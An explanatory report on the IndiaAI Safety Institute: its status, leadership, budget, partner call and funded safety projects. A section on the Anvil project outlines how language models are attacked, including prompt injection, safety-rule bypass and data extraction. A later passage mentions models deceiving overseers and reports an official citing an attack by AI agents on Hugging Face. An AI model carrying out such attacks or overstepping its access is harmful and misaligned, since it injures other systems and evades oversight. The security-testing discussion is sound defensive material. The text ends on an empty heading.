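# The IndiaAI Safety Institute: founding, leadership and hub-and-spoke structure

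## What India announced, and what has been set up

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is the Indian government's body for research on AI safety. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced it on 30 January 2025. The government has since published a mandate for it and invited universities and companies to work for it, but official accounts of its status conflict. In May 2025 the programme that houses the institute described it as already established. In October 2026 that programme's chief operating officer still treated its formal constitution as a future event.

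An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests AI systems for risk and develops ways to measure that risk. Britain launched one around its AI summit in November 2023, and other governments soon followed with institutes that were set up quite differently. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) compares them. The United States put its institute inside a standards agency, and Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. The European Union's AI Office, which serves as the EU's institute, has legal powers under the EU's AI Act. The British institute has no regulatory powers, but it had tested five AI models by mid-2024.

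### The IndiaAI Mission and its smallest pillar

India's institute sits inside the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. The cabinet approved the Mission on 7 March 2024 with 10,371.92 crore rupees over five years (a crore is ten million, so the sum is roughly $1.2 billion). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, MeitY for short, runs it through a unit called IndiaAI, a division of the Digital India Corporation, which is a company under the ministry. The work falls into seven "pillars". MeitY gave their budgets to a parliamentary committee, which printed them in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026):

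| Pillar | Purpose | Crore rupees, five years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to AI chips | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian-built foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Support for AI startups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships and training labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI tools for public problems | 689.05 | 6.6% |
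| Datasets Platform | Public-sector data fit for AI | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Safety and responsible-AI work | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

The institute belongs to the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which has a budget of 20.46 crore rupees (about $2.5 million). The Mission sets aside five times as much for overheads. Timing may partly explain the pillar's small budget. The cabinet approved the Mission's overall budget ten months before Vaishnaw announced the institute, and MeitY's early descriptions of the pillar list research projects, self-assessment checklists and guidelines, but no institute. Unless the government finds money elsewhere, the pillar's budget has to cover both the projects and the institute.

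SuperKalam's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), an exam-preparation site's summary of a government release, wrongly assigns the whole 10,371 crore to the safety pillar, about five hundred times the real amount. The standing committee noted a 50 per cent cut to the Mission's annual funding for the financial year 2026-27, according to a trade-press report, *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays*.

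### The debate of 2024

In a June 2024 essay for Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment, Mohanty and Bharadwaj made an early public case for an Indian institute. They argued that India was already funding home-grown safety tools, and that an institute could give this work expertise and institutional backing. It would also, they said, keep India in the international conversation that the other institutes had begun. They further argued that a country able to test AI systems itself has less need of burdensome regulation, and that products tested at home would enter foreign markets more easily. They expected the private sector to support the idea.

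Three months later their own director, Chaudhuri (2024), reported more divided opinion in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, based on conversations with people in industry, government and civil society. Supporters thought an Indian institute could bring the concerns of poorer countries into global norms and supply testing skills that the government did not necessarily have. Sceptics, including industry representatives and policymakers, feared it would add another bureaucracy to a field already crowded with ministries. Some asked whether India was considering the idea only because "the West" wanted it to.

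Chaudhuri traced much of this scepticism to a belief that the existing institutes were essentially rule-making bodies. The belief was wrong about most of them, as the British case shows, but it was grounded in Indian experience of administrative overreach, and he tried to address it in his proposal. He proposed a centre based at a leading technology university or an incubation hub, with links to outside groups working on different aspects of AI. Technologists from Kenya or Nauru would work there alongside Germans and Americans, with access to cheap computing power and open-source language models adapted to local data. Regulation would stay with the ministries, and he wrote that the centre did not even need to be called an institute. The proposal is attractive as development policy, but it barely addresses how to find out whether a given AI system is dangerous.

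In October 2024, Jameela Sahiba of The Dialogue, a technology-policy think tank in New Delhi, put forward a plan closer to the one India adopted. *India's AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024) proposed a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central body coordinates work that outside institutions carry out. The spokes would include startups, large companies, universities, civil society groups and government bodies. Sahiba wanted the institute to advise policymakers and companies as well as test systems and set standards, and to focus on AI as hospitals, banks and logistics firms actually use it. She also asked for good funding and first-rate researchers.

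MeitY held its own consultation with industry, academics, civil society and international bodies. The ministry later told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the purpose was to weigh the merits of an institute that would "rigorously assess AI models", evaluate risks and ensure safeguards. This role is close to the British conception of such an institute, and more demanding than the mandate that followed.

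The question that worried Chaudhuri's sceptics came up in parliament on 20 December 2024. Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, asked whether the government saw the institute as an adviser and not a regulator, and whether it had settled a procedure for choosing the members. The junior minister Jitin Prasada gave a single written answer to all parts of the question, published as MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). He described the government's "AI for All" slogan, India's places in international AI rankings and progress under each of the seven pillars. He mentioned the institute only at the end, where he reported the consultation, and did not say whether it would advise or regulate, or how its members would be chosen. The ministry may not have decided yet, as the announcement was still six weeks away.

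### The announcement and the mandate

On 30 January 2025, Vaishnaw announced the institute along with a supply of more than 18,000 AI chips, a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models, and funding for 18 AI applications. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) briefly describes the institute, which would address AI risks, cooperate with universities, startups, industry and ministries, and do research on Indian datasets suited to the country's social and linguistic diversity. The IndiaAI Mission would "incubate" it on a hub-and-spoke model. The release gave no starting date, budget or legal form. A day later, the Mission's portal published much the same text under the title *India Takes the Lead* (2025).

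The mandate followed on 9 May 2025, when IndiaAI published a call for institutions to become partners. It gives the institute four tasks:

- to drive research on indigenous tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce AI risks;
- to create India-specific frameworks, guidelines and protocols for AI governance;
- to lead training and awareness programmes;
- to strengthen India's preparedness for next-generation AI systems.

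The last of these is the vaguest, because the call does not specify which systems are meant or what preparing for them would involve.

In the same document, IndiaAI makes the institute "responsible for ensuring" that AI in India is safe and for protecting citizens from any harm its use might cause. But the four tasks include no power to inspect a developer, see a model before release, license it, order its withdrawal or impose a fine. They do not expressly include testing companies' models either, although such tests would need benchmarks. With this mandate, the institute could examine a commercial system only if the developer agreed or had already made the system public.

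Later policy documents show that the government intended this. During 2025 a MeitY committee drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines, a set of principles and recommendations for industry and regulators. According to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, Prasada told the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025 that the guidelines introduce no new statutory mechanisms such as independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies. They rely on existing law, chiefly the Information Technology Act, the 2023 data-protection act and sector-specific rules. An official explainer of 15 February 2026, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), likewise assigns technical validation, safety research and guidance to the institute, and enforcement to sectoral regulators.

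O'Brien's question was answered about a year late, in other documents, which give the institute an advisory role. Parliament could change that, and the guidelines list new laws for emerging risks among their long-term measures. For now, though, there is little basis for the fear of another regulator.

### Announced, established, constituted

It is harder to say whether this adviser exists yet, because officials have used several words for its status interchangeably. A body is *announced* once a minister says the government will create it. It is *established*, in the loose sense that officials often use, once the government gives it a name and tasks and treats it as existing. It is *formally constituted* when it is created by an order that names its members and terms of reference, by registration as a society or company, or by an act of parliament. MeitY's usage elsewhere fits this last sense.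 When it told the standing committee about another body, the Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee, it gave the month of constitution, April 2024, and listed the terms of reference.

The January 2025 release announced the institute in the future tense. Just over three months later, IndiaAI wrote in its call for partners that the institute "has been established". The call's details suggest that this claim has limited support. IndiaAI issued the call on its own portal and under its own grant conditions, and it directed questions to a MeitY mailbox labelled for a different initiative, the Global Partnership on AI. The founding act that the call mentions is the launch of the Mission in March 2024, and it cites no order or registration for the institute itself.

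MeitY's answers to the standing committee are even less consistent. In one, the ministry wrote that the institute "has been launched" and, in the next sentence, that it "will be set up". Another answer says it "is being established". When the committee asked directly about the institute's status, MeitY replied that India "will establish" one. The answers are undated, and internal references place several of them in the first half of 2025, so they do not reliably show the institute's status in 2026. Their inconsistency is good evidence that the ministry's drafters did not choose these verbs with legal care. The committee kept the future tense in the report it adopted on 27 March 2026.

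The Press Information Bureau's explainer of February 2026 is also inconsistent about whether the institute exists. Its summary lists the institute among the new bodies that the guidelines recommend establishing. Further down, the guidelines are said to recommend giving the institute adequate resources, which implies that it already exists. The explainer's list of existing institutions of Indian AI governance includes MeitY and the government think tank NITI Aayog but not the institute.

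The government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), reported in its issue of 16–31 March 2026 that the institute "is working" to build safety, security and trust in AI. This adds little to the case that the institute was operating by 2026, because the passage appears to be reused from older text. The accompanying text mentions eight research projects, the same number as in the announcement of January 2025, and describes a set of themes as still under evaluation, although the Mission had already invited proposals on them by the time of that announcement.

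A government release of July 2026 seems to have described the institute in the same way. Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a summary for civil-service candidates, says the institute "has been set up" on a hub-and-spoke model. SuperKalam's summary of the release uses the word "established", in a phrase that nearly repeats the call of May 2025. Both are third-party paraphrases, and one of the sites misread the Mission's budget, so they cannot confirm the government's exact words. They do support the conclusion that the government was presenting the institute as already operating in the summer of 2026.

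However, a remark by Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, suggested that the institute had not yet been formally constituted. He was speaking on 7 October 2026 at the India Mobile Congress, a trade event in New Delhi. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported him as saying that the Safe and Trusted AI pillar had 13 projects and that the Mission meant to add more after the formal constitution of the AI Safety Institute. "Formal constitution" is the reporter's paraphrase, and it could refer to something as modest as naming a governing board. Still, an official in his post would know whether that step had been taken.

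A week earlier, a Hindustan Times opinion piece, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), had gone further. Its headline implies that the country has none, and its summary defines such institutes as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring them. The headline is defensible by that definition, because none of the official descriptions quoted here names a model that the Indian institute has tested.

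The ministry's usage is also defensible if "established" means only that work under this name is under way. Taken together, the statements best fit an institute that exists as an activity of the IndiaAI Mission, relies on IndiaAI's legal standing and grant rules, and had not become a body in its own right as of 7 October 2026. This is an inference from how officials talk, and a founding order would disprove it. The difference matters in practice because Shrivastava tied the expansion of the project portfolio to the institute becoming a separate body.

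At the same congress, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. This is a sweeping claim from a conference stage, but Vatsa's own institute holds one of the pillar's research grants, for a project on making trained models forget selected material. If he is right, work named in the mandate's first task had produced nothing usable in the seventeen months since IndiaAI published the mandate.

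## Who leads, staffs and oversees the institute

The government does not appear to have publicly named a director or advisory board for the institute, or published a staff list. Abhishek Singh was chief executive of the whole IndiaAI Mission until the spring of 2026. Outsiders often mistake him for the institute's head, understandably, since it had no formal constitution of its own and the Mission's officials spoke for it. Vaishnaw, as minister, announces policy and answers for it in parliament, and the Mission's chief executive is responsible for all seven of its pillars. A director of the institute would decide what to test and whom to hire. An inter-ministerial group and an expert committee are supposed to steer AI policy across the government.

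| Post | At the launch, January 2025 | From June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Ashwini Vaishnaw | Ashwini Vaishnaw |
| Chief executive, IndiaAI Mission | Abhishek Singh | Saurabh Vijay |
| Chief operating officer, IndiaAI Mission | Kavita Bhatia | Sudeep Shrivastava |
| Director of the institute | None named | None named |

IndiaAI's launch notice lists Singh and Bhatia among the officials present at Vaishnaw's announcement, but does not list a post in the institute for either of them. Inc42's *Bhashini CEO Amitabh Nag Gets Additional Charge As Director Of IndiaAI* covers a narrower job than its title suggests. Nag, who runs the government's language-translation programme, became director of the Mission's datasets platform and its application-development work. His appointment shows that the Mission names directors below its chief executive, so a director for the institute would not be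 a new kind of post.

### The change of leadership in 2026

Singh belongs to the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the senior civil service whose officers move between departments throughout their careers. According to SEMICON India's speaker profile, *Abhishek Singh*, he was an executive director at the Food Corporation of India, where he handled IT, engineering and storage. From 2017 to 2019 he was principal secretary to the chief minister of Nagaland, responsible for urban development, personnel reforms, and law and order. He then spent five years running several of the central government's digital bodies, including the Digital India Corporation.

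Under Singh, the Mission announced the institute, published its mandate and invited partners to apply. Even the Mission was never his full-time job. He also oversaw emerging technologies, cyber security and digital skilling as an additional secretary at MeitY, and was director general of the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT service.

An order of 31 March 2026 abruptly moved him to the National Testing Agency, which runs national entrance examinations, as director general. Business Today (2026) noted that the order came a month after India's international AI summit, which had drawn criticism for logistical and security lapses, and that the testing agency was under scrutiny over its computer-based exams. Neither fact establishes why he was moved. The government named no successor at the time, and the Mission went without a chief executive for about two months.

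The replacement was Saurabh Vijay. IndianMandarins, a site that tracks civil-service postings, reported on 2 June in *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026) that he would take the job as an "additional charge", the Indian term for a second post held alongside the main one. His main post is chief executive of the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The Mission welcomed him on 5 June, along with Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary at MeitY, as chief operating officer. Vijay trained as a civil engineer at IIT Delhi. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that he had previously managed expenditure in the Maharashtra state finance department.

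Shrivastava's predecessor, Bhatia, came from the ministry's technical ranks. Digital India, the government's digital programme, lists her at the launch of the Governance Guidelines as a Scientist "G", a senior technical grade. Shrivastava is a joint secretary, an administrative rank, so the change may have left the Mission with less technical experience in its top two posts, although the announcement gives no details of Shrivastava's background.

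### Generalists with several jobs

Part-time leadership matters more for a safety institute than for most government programmes. Its head has to judge whether a benchmark measures the intended risk, how far a test on a public version of a model applies to the version a hospital will use, and when a result is serious enough to take to a minister. These are research judgements, and officials without research experience have to rely on others to make them. Good researchers also tend to want a director who understands their work.

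Vijay has limited time for the institute. He already runs what MeitY calls the largest biometric identity system in the world, so he can give the Mission only part of his week, and the institute sits in the smallest of the Mission's seven pillars. Frequent transfers make this worse, because a new chief executive has to learn the field from the beginning and may have other priorities.

There is a reasonable case for having an administrator lead the institute. In October 2026 it still lacked a formal constitution, published staff and a separate budget. Obtaining these is administrative work, and a senior IAS officer who has managed a state's expenditure is probably better at it than a professor of machine learning. Vijay also has experience with technology through Aadhaar, a large technical system with serious security problems to manage. The hub-and-spoke design further reduces the need for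 a researcher in charge, since it leaves most of the research to universities and companies.

On balance, having a generalist at the top of the Mission is defensible, but the absence of a known technical director beneath him is much harder to defend. India has candidates for such a post. *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) reports that MeitY chose Balaraman Ravindran, head of the data science and AI department at IIT Madras, to lead the committee drafting its AI governance guidelines. The ministry could likewise appoint a technical expert to head the institute without changing who runs the Mission.

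### The institute in the Governance Guidelines

MeitY released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, formally unveiled them (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The guidelines give the institute a larger role than its May 2025 mandate did, especially in testing. They recommend that it "test and evaluate AI systems for risks" and act as the main body guiding the safe development and use of AI in India.

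The drafting committee proposed ten functions for the institute. Some are typical of a safety institute, such as drafting standards, evaluation metrics and testing frameworks, or representing India in the international network of institutes. Less typically, it would also forecast AI's effects on labour and competition, and foster partnerships with companies to build tools for law enforcement. Elsewhere in the document, the committee asks it for guidance notes or model codes explaining how existing laws apply to AI developers. This is a lot of work for a body with no published staff. The committee's main provision for staffing is a "dedicated secretariat" for research, drafting and capacity building, with no stated headcount or budget.

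Two new bodies would sit above the institute. An AI Governance Group, a small, permanent inter-agency body, would coordinate policy across ministries and regulators. The committee suggested that the office of Sood, the principal scientific adviser, chair the group, with members from five ministries and departments, including home affairs and external affairs, from regulators such as the central bank, and from NITI Aayog. MeitY would appoint the second body, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee, to brief the group. Its members would have experience in fields such as machine learning, law, public administration and national security.

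The institute would give both risk assessments, policy recommendations and updates on whether industry is complying. It is not on the suggested membership list of the Governance Group, although the committee called that list illustrative. Without legal powers of its own, the institute would have to base its compliance updates on what companies disclose voluntarily or what regulators pass on.

The division of labour is also less clear than it looks on the organisation chart. The committee gave the study of emerging risks and regulatory gaps to both the Governance Group and the institute, and put the same subjects on the expert committee's list of briefings. A sensible reading is that the institute gathers evidence, the experts interpret it and the group decides, though the text does not require the experts to wait for the institute's evidence. If the institute has no staff, the experts will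 have to work without that evidence.

The government had set up the inter-ministerial group by April 2026, under the longer name AI Governance and Economic Group. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that officials expected the group to push for a single legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India, and to concentrate funding on a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education that could show measurable results within 12 to 18 months. A separate expert committee, with members from the IITs and industry, would advise the group.

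Both plans could affect the institute. A legal framework would need somebody to work out what counts as a dangerous system, which a testing body could clearly help with. The funding plan is less promising for the institute, because safety research rarely produces results a minister can show within a year. The new group also adds to an already crowded set of government AI bodies. MeitY told parliament that on 2 June 2025 the government had set up another committee, under the principal scientific adviser, to coordinate its AI initiatives and avoid duplication. The sceptics who feared one more bureaucracy in 2024 had a point about crowding, although the institute itself has so far added little to it.

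### Money, staff and the answers to parliament

The institute has no published budget of its own. It shares the safety pillar's 20.46 crore rupees with the research projects, which is about 4 crore a year for both if spread evenly over five years. MeitY told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that it had allocated about 1,085 crore rupees to subsidise the use of AI chips, some 53 times the pillar's entire budget.

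The Mission's annual funding fell by half to 1,000 crore rupees for 2026-27. *Union Budget 2026-27* (2026), an analysis from a policy lab at O.P. Jindal Global University, attributed the cut to past trends and to the ministry's "limited absorption capacity", meaning that MeitY had struggled to spend the money it already had. If the safety pillar received its usual 0.2 per cent share of the new sum, it would have about 2 crore rupees for the year, or less than $250,000. This figure is only an illustration, since the ministry can change how it divides the money between pillars each year.

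The institute would need a larger budget to test advanced models regularly, but the extra money might go unspent without approved posts and somebody authorised to fill them. Computing power is probably easier to obtain than experienced evaluators. The Mission offers chips to researchers and startups at around 65 rupees an hour, so one crore rupees would buy roughly 150,000 chip-hours. It has no comparable scheme for supplying evaluators, although its fellowships may eventually produce some.

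The standing committee's report, which its chairman presented to parliament on 30 March 2026, the day before the order that moved Singh, adds little detail. In its most useful exchange, members asked whether any authority or person in India periodically checked AI models for accuracy. MeitY did not name one, but pointed to auditing tools that the safety pillar was funding, the national auditor's framework for examining AI in the public sector, and a consultation paper from the securities regulator. In the same reply it described the institute as a centre for research on AI governance, with no mention of auditing.

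That answer appears to date from mid-2025, before the guidelines gave the institute a testing role, so it may no longer reflect the ministry's intentions. A later reply, with figures from February 2026, describes the Mission's chip supply, datasets and training courses in detail, including the number of downloads, but has only one line on the institute, covering its launch and the number of applications from would-be partners. MeitY did not name a director or give a headcount or test results in either reply.

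### The delayed consultation paper

The drafting committee had concluded in 2025 that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage, but by the autumn of 2026 the government had changed its mind. On 8 October, Vaishnaw said the time had come for a regulatory framework and promised a consultation paper within a month. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reported that safety would be the paper's most important subject, alongside deepfakes, cyber security, psychological harm and skills. Vaishnaw also said that industry had to take primary responsibility for the risks, and that law could not regulate AI without technical measures.

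He went further on 23 October, when he told a conference in New Delhi that the risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that he had promised consultations would begin in the following weeks. The consultation paper was still outstanding on 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

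Vaishnaw's reported remarks do not link the paper to any role for the institute. He said he would ask "the department", meaning MeitY, to write it. Yet the subject falls squarely within the institute's proposed functions under the guidelines, which include analysing emerging risks and gaps in regulation. So does the stated reason for the delay, which is that the ministry has to rethink the paper because AI models have advanced. A technical body that follows those advances could help the ministry, and the paper would be a natural place to state whether the institute will have the staff and legal access to follow them.

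## How the hub, the partner institutions and the projects fit together

Officials have described the spokes of the institute's hub-and-spoke design in two ways. In January 2025 MeitY wrote that research institutions and private companies would join the hub by "taking up projects" under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. By May IndiaAI planned a closer relationship, in which each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" and the cells together would serve as the institute's "decentralised capacity".

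A spoke is a grant holder with a project under the January wording, but more like a branch office inside a university or company under the May wording. The difference matters because the Mission has funded 13 projects but does not appear to have named any partners.

### The call for partnerships

IndiaAI opened the call on 9 May 2025 with a deadline of 9 June, later extended to 9 July. Universities, research bodies, government agencies, companies, trusts and startups could apply if they had expertise in AI and the infrastructure to use it. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, universities also needed a working laboratory with project staff and published research, while companies had to be at least 51 per cent owned by Indian citizens or people of Indian origin and could not be subsidiaries of foreign corporations. The ownership rule keeps foreign AI developers from evaluating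 their own products, but it also excludes their Indian research laboratories, which probably employ some of the country's most experienced specialists in large models.

The hub decides what each partner does. According to fundsforNGOs, it considers the partner's expertise, the areas in which the partner offers help, its detailed proposal for each area, the make-up of its proposed cell and the institute's work plan. The possible areas are safety research, legal and ethical frameworks, data standards, training, product development, testing, and AI metrology (the science of measuring what AI systems do). IndiaAI described each partner's scope of work as "dynamic", so the hub could change a cell's tasks as new risks appear.

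Partners receive the money as grant-in-aid, public funding for an approved purpose that the recipient has to account for. They must cover at least half the cost themselves and cannot spend the grant on hardware, according to Kumar's article for a startup news site, *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem*.

The Mission's usual conditions are strict, judging by IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool*, an undated call for research projects. It caps funding at one crore rupees (about $120,000) for one year. Grantees must report progress at least every six months, submit audited accounts and return unspent money. They need permission to collaborate with foreigners. They own any intellectual property, but the government can use it free for non-commercial purposes, and IndiaAI can take it over without compensation "in the interest of Indian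 sovereignty". The terms for partners may differ.

Under the scheme, a hypothetical technical university in Gujarat would submit one proposal of at most 20 pages, offering to test AI systems and train officials. According to Kumar, it would need a cell head with more than ten years' experience in AI and at least three technical staff, with one person stationed at MeitY in New Delhi. If the cell costs 80 lakh (8 million) rupees a year, the university would pay at least 40 lakh and use its own servers.

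The hub might then ask the cell whether a health chatbot gives dangerous advice to people who mix Gujarati and English. The cell would write test questions with doctors and native speakers, put each question to the chatbot several times, and score the answers against a fixed rule. It would deliver the questions, the scores and a report. The call contains no procedure for checking a cell's results, publishing them or warning the chatbot's developer.

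### No named partners

IndiaAI does not appear to have published a list of chosen partners. About seven months after the application deadline, MeitY gave the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology the number of applications but did not name any successful applicants. The Mission may be waiting until the institute is formally constituted before it signs up partners, although it funded research projects without that step.

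The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras is an obvious candidate for a partner institution, but there is little evidence that it is one. CeRAI's web page *AISI (AI Safety Institute)* has a title and menus but no text. The centre certainly works with the Mission, since MeitY's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025) announced a joint event on AI safety in Chennai on 10 and 11 December 2025. The programme, CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, included a panel on an "AI Safety Commons" for poorer countries, with prospective speakers from the British institute, Infosys and IIT Jodhpur. Hosting a conference is a much smaller commitment than staffing a cell and does not make IIT Madras a partner.

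A research grant does not make an institution a partner, although a university could be both a grantee and a partner. IIT Madras has a share in one grant. A grantee receives money for research it proposed and delivers a tool or method, while a partner maintains a standing team and accepts work that the hub assigns.

### The 13 funded projects

The Mission chose its first eight Responsible AI projects in October 2024, three months before Vaishnaw announced the institute. News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects* (2024) reported that more than 2,000 proposals had come in. MeitY listed the selected projects for parliament that December and again in the release announcing the institute, so they are easy to mistake for the institute's own work.

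IndiaAI opened a second round on 10 December 2024 and received more than 400 proposals. MeitY's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection*, published on 7 October 2025, lists the five winners.

In the table, TEC stands for the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body. DIAT stands for the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology. The NITs and IIITs are technical institutes, separate from the better-known IITs. The first eight rows are the 2024 projects.

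| Institution | Theme | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| IIT Jodhpur | Machine unlearning | Make open-source generative models forget selected material |
| IIT Roorkee | Synthetic data | Reduce bias in datasets and in model training |
| NIT Raipur | Bias mitigation | Reduce bias in medical image analysis and diagnosis |
| DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology | Explainable AI | Analyse behaviour in crowds, for security, with results people can interpret |
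| IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC | Privacy | Train models across separate datasets in ways that withstand attack |
| IIIT Delhi, TEC | Ethical certification | Certify fairness through risk assessment, choice of metrics and bias tests |
| Civic Data Labs | Algorithm auditing | Build ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for involving citizens in audits |
| Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | Governance testing | Build Track-LLM to fill gaps in the testing of language models |
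| IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Deepfake detection | Build Saakshya, a detection and governance framework |
| IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh forensic services | Deepfake detection | Build AI Vishleshak to detect fake audio and video and forged signatures |
| IIT Kharagpur | Deepfake detection | Detect fake voices in real time |
| Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Bias mitigation | Benchmark gender bias in language models for agriculture |
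| Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Penetration testing | Build Anvil, a tool for attacking and evaluating generative AI |

MeitY's January 2025 release listed five themes for the second round: watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. Three of the five winners work on deepfakes, and MeitY filed none under the other four themes. Either the proposals on those subjects were weak or the pillar had too little money to fund them. If all 13 projects received one crore rupees each, the maximum in the stress-testing call, they would use up nearly two-thirds of the pillar's five-year budget.

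### How three of the projects would work

MeitY's announcements describe what the teams set out to build but give no test results, which is normal when a funder has just chosen its projects. Singh said in Outlook Business' *Govt, academia developing AI tools for bias detection, privacy and auditing* that anyone building an AI application should be able to check it with these tools. Three of the projects show how difficult that would be.

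**Machine unlearning.** Training spreads what a neural network learns from a document across billions of numerical weights, so it can't be deleted like a record in a database. The sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without the document, which is far too expensive to do for every request.

Machine unlearning is a cheaper approximation. One common method divides the data into a "forget" set and a "retain" set, then adjusts the existing weights to minimise

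L(retain) − λ × L(forget)

where L is the model's average error on each set and λ is a number the researchers choose. Reducing the first term keeps the model accurate on everything it should still know. The minus sign rewards errors on the material it should forget. If λ is too small the model still remembers, and if it is too large the model loses related knowledge that it ought to keep.

MeitY describes the aim at IIT Jodhpur as targeted forgetting with minimal damage to overall performance, the same trade-off, but it has not said which method the team uses. Proving success is difficult with any method, because a model may refuse to repeat a passage when asked directly, yet produce it when the user rephrases the question or after a little more training. A good test would compare the altered model with one trained from scratch without the forget set, which is feasible for small models. For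 open-source models, unlearning also does not change copies of the original that people have already downloaded.

**Saakshya** is Hindi for "evidence", and the project's full title describes a "Multi-Agent, RAG-Enhanced Framework". RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model before the model writes its answer. "Multi-agent" means several AI components divide the work.

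MeitY has not published a technical description, but the title suggests how the system could work. One component might check for odd lighting on a face while another compares lip movements with the sound. A third could search a library of known fakes or legal rules, and a final one would combine the findings into a report. Such a report would be more useful to a court than a bare probability. But language models sometimes give false reasons for their conclusions, so the team would have to test the explanations as well as the verdicts.

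The rarity of fakes is also a problem. Suppose one video in a thousand is fake, and a detector catches 95 per cent of fakes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine videos. Out of 1,000 videos, it would flag about 51, of which only about one would be fake. A detector that scores well in the laboratory could therefore still be useless for screening a social network, although it might help a forensic examiner who already has reason to suspect a video.

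**Anvil.** A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Attacks on a language model mostly use text. A tester might try to get the model to ignore its safety rules, extract private data from it, or hide instructions in a document it will read (prompt injection). A typical tool sends the model a library of such attacks, varies the wording, judges each response and reports how often the attacks succeed.

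An attack with a 1 per cent success rate has about a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, so a useful tool has to report what happens under repeated attack. Its developers also have to keep adding new attacks as old ones stop working. MeitY has released only Anvil's title and the names of its developers, so it is not clear how they plan to do either. A one-year grant would make it difficult to keep the tool up to date.

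### Where the design is strong and weak

The strongest argument for the hub-and-spoke design is that models need to be tested in many languages. India's constitution recognises 22, and many people mix them with English in a single sentence. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Marathi, and finding such failures requires native speakers who know how to test models. One office in Delhi would struggle to employ such people for every language, but universities across the country already have some of them.

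The design also suits what much of Indian industry seems to want. Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026) reported calls for a safety framework that fits the country's languages and its "application-led ecosystem", in which companies mainly build products on existing models. The design is also cheap because partners provide their own laboratories and half the money.

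Cheap spokes still need a competent hub that can decide which risks matter most, notice when two cells are doing the same work and check surprising results. The rule that each cell sends a person to MeitY could help more than it first appears to, because ten partners would give the hub ten people without any new civil-service posts. But those people would still work for universities and companies, and would be badly placed to reject their own employers' findings.

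It is also unclear who would be responsible for a mistake. If one cell approved a medical chatbot and another found it unsafe in a different language, the call does not establish whose judgement would stand. Companies and startups can be partners, so a firm could help to write the tests that its own products will face. Kumar presented this as an attraction, telling startups they could shape "the regulatory future of AI in India". Experts at the hub could manage this conflict of interest by checking the tests, but the institute has not published a staff list.

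The biggest gap is in work on the most advanced models. Seven of the 13 projects are about bias or deepfakes. These are real problems in India, but no project has the stated aim of finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, deceive its overseers or break into computers on its own. Business Standard reported that Shrivastava argued for guardrails at the India Mobile Congress by citing Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, another AI company. Anvil tests whether outsiders can attack a model, so it would not address the danger of a model attacking others.

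The funding rules make this gap harder to close. IndiaAI does not supply computing power under the stress-testing call, and one crore rupees would pay for little testing of frontier models. It would be better to have a small in-house team test the most advanced models while the spokes handle languages and applications. Without such a team, the hub would have to trust foreign evaluations of the systems that most worry its officials.

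### Vatsa's missing benchmark

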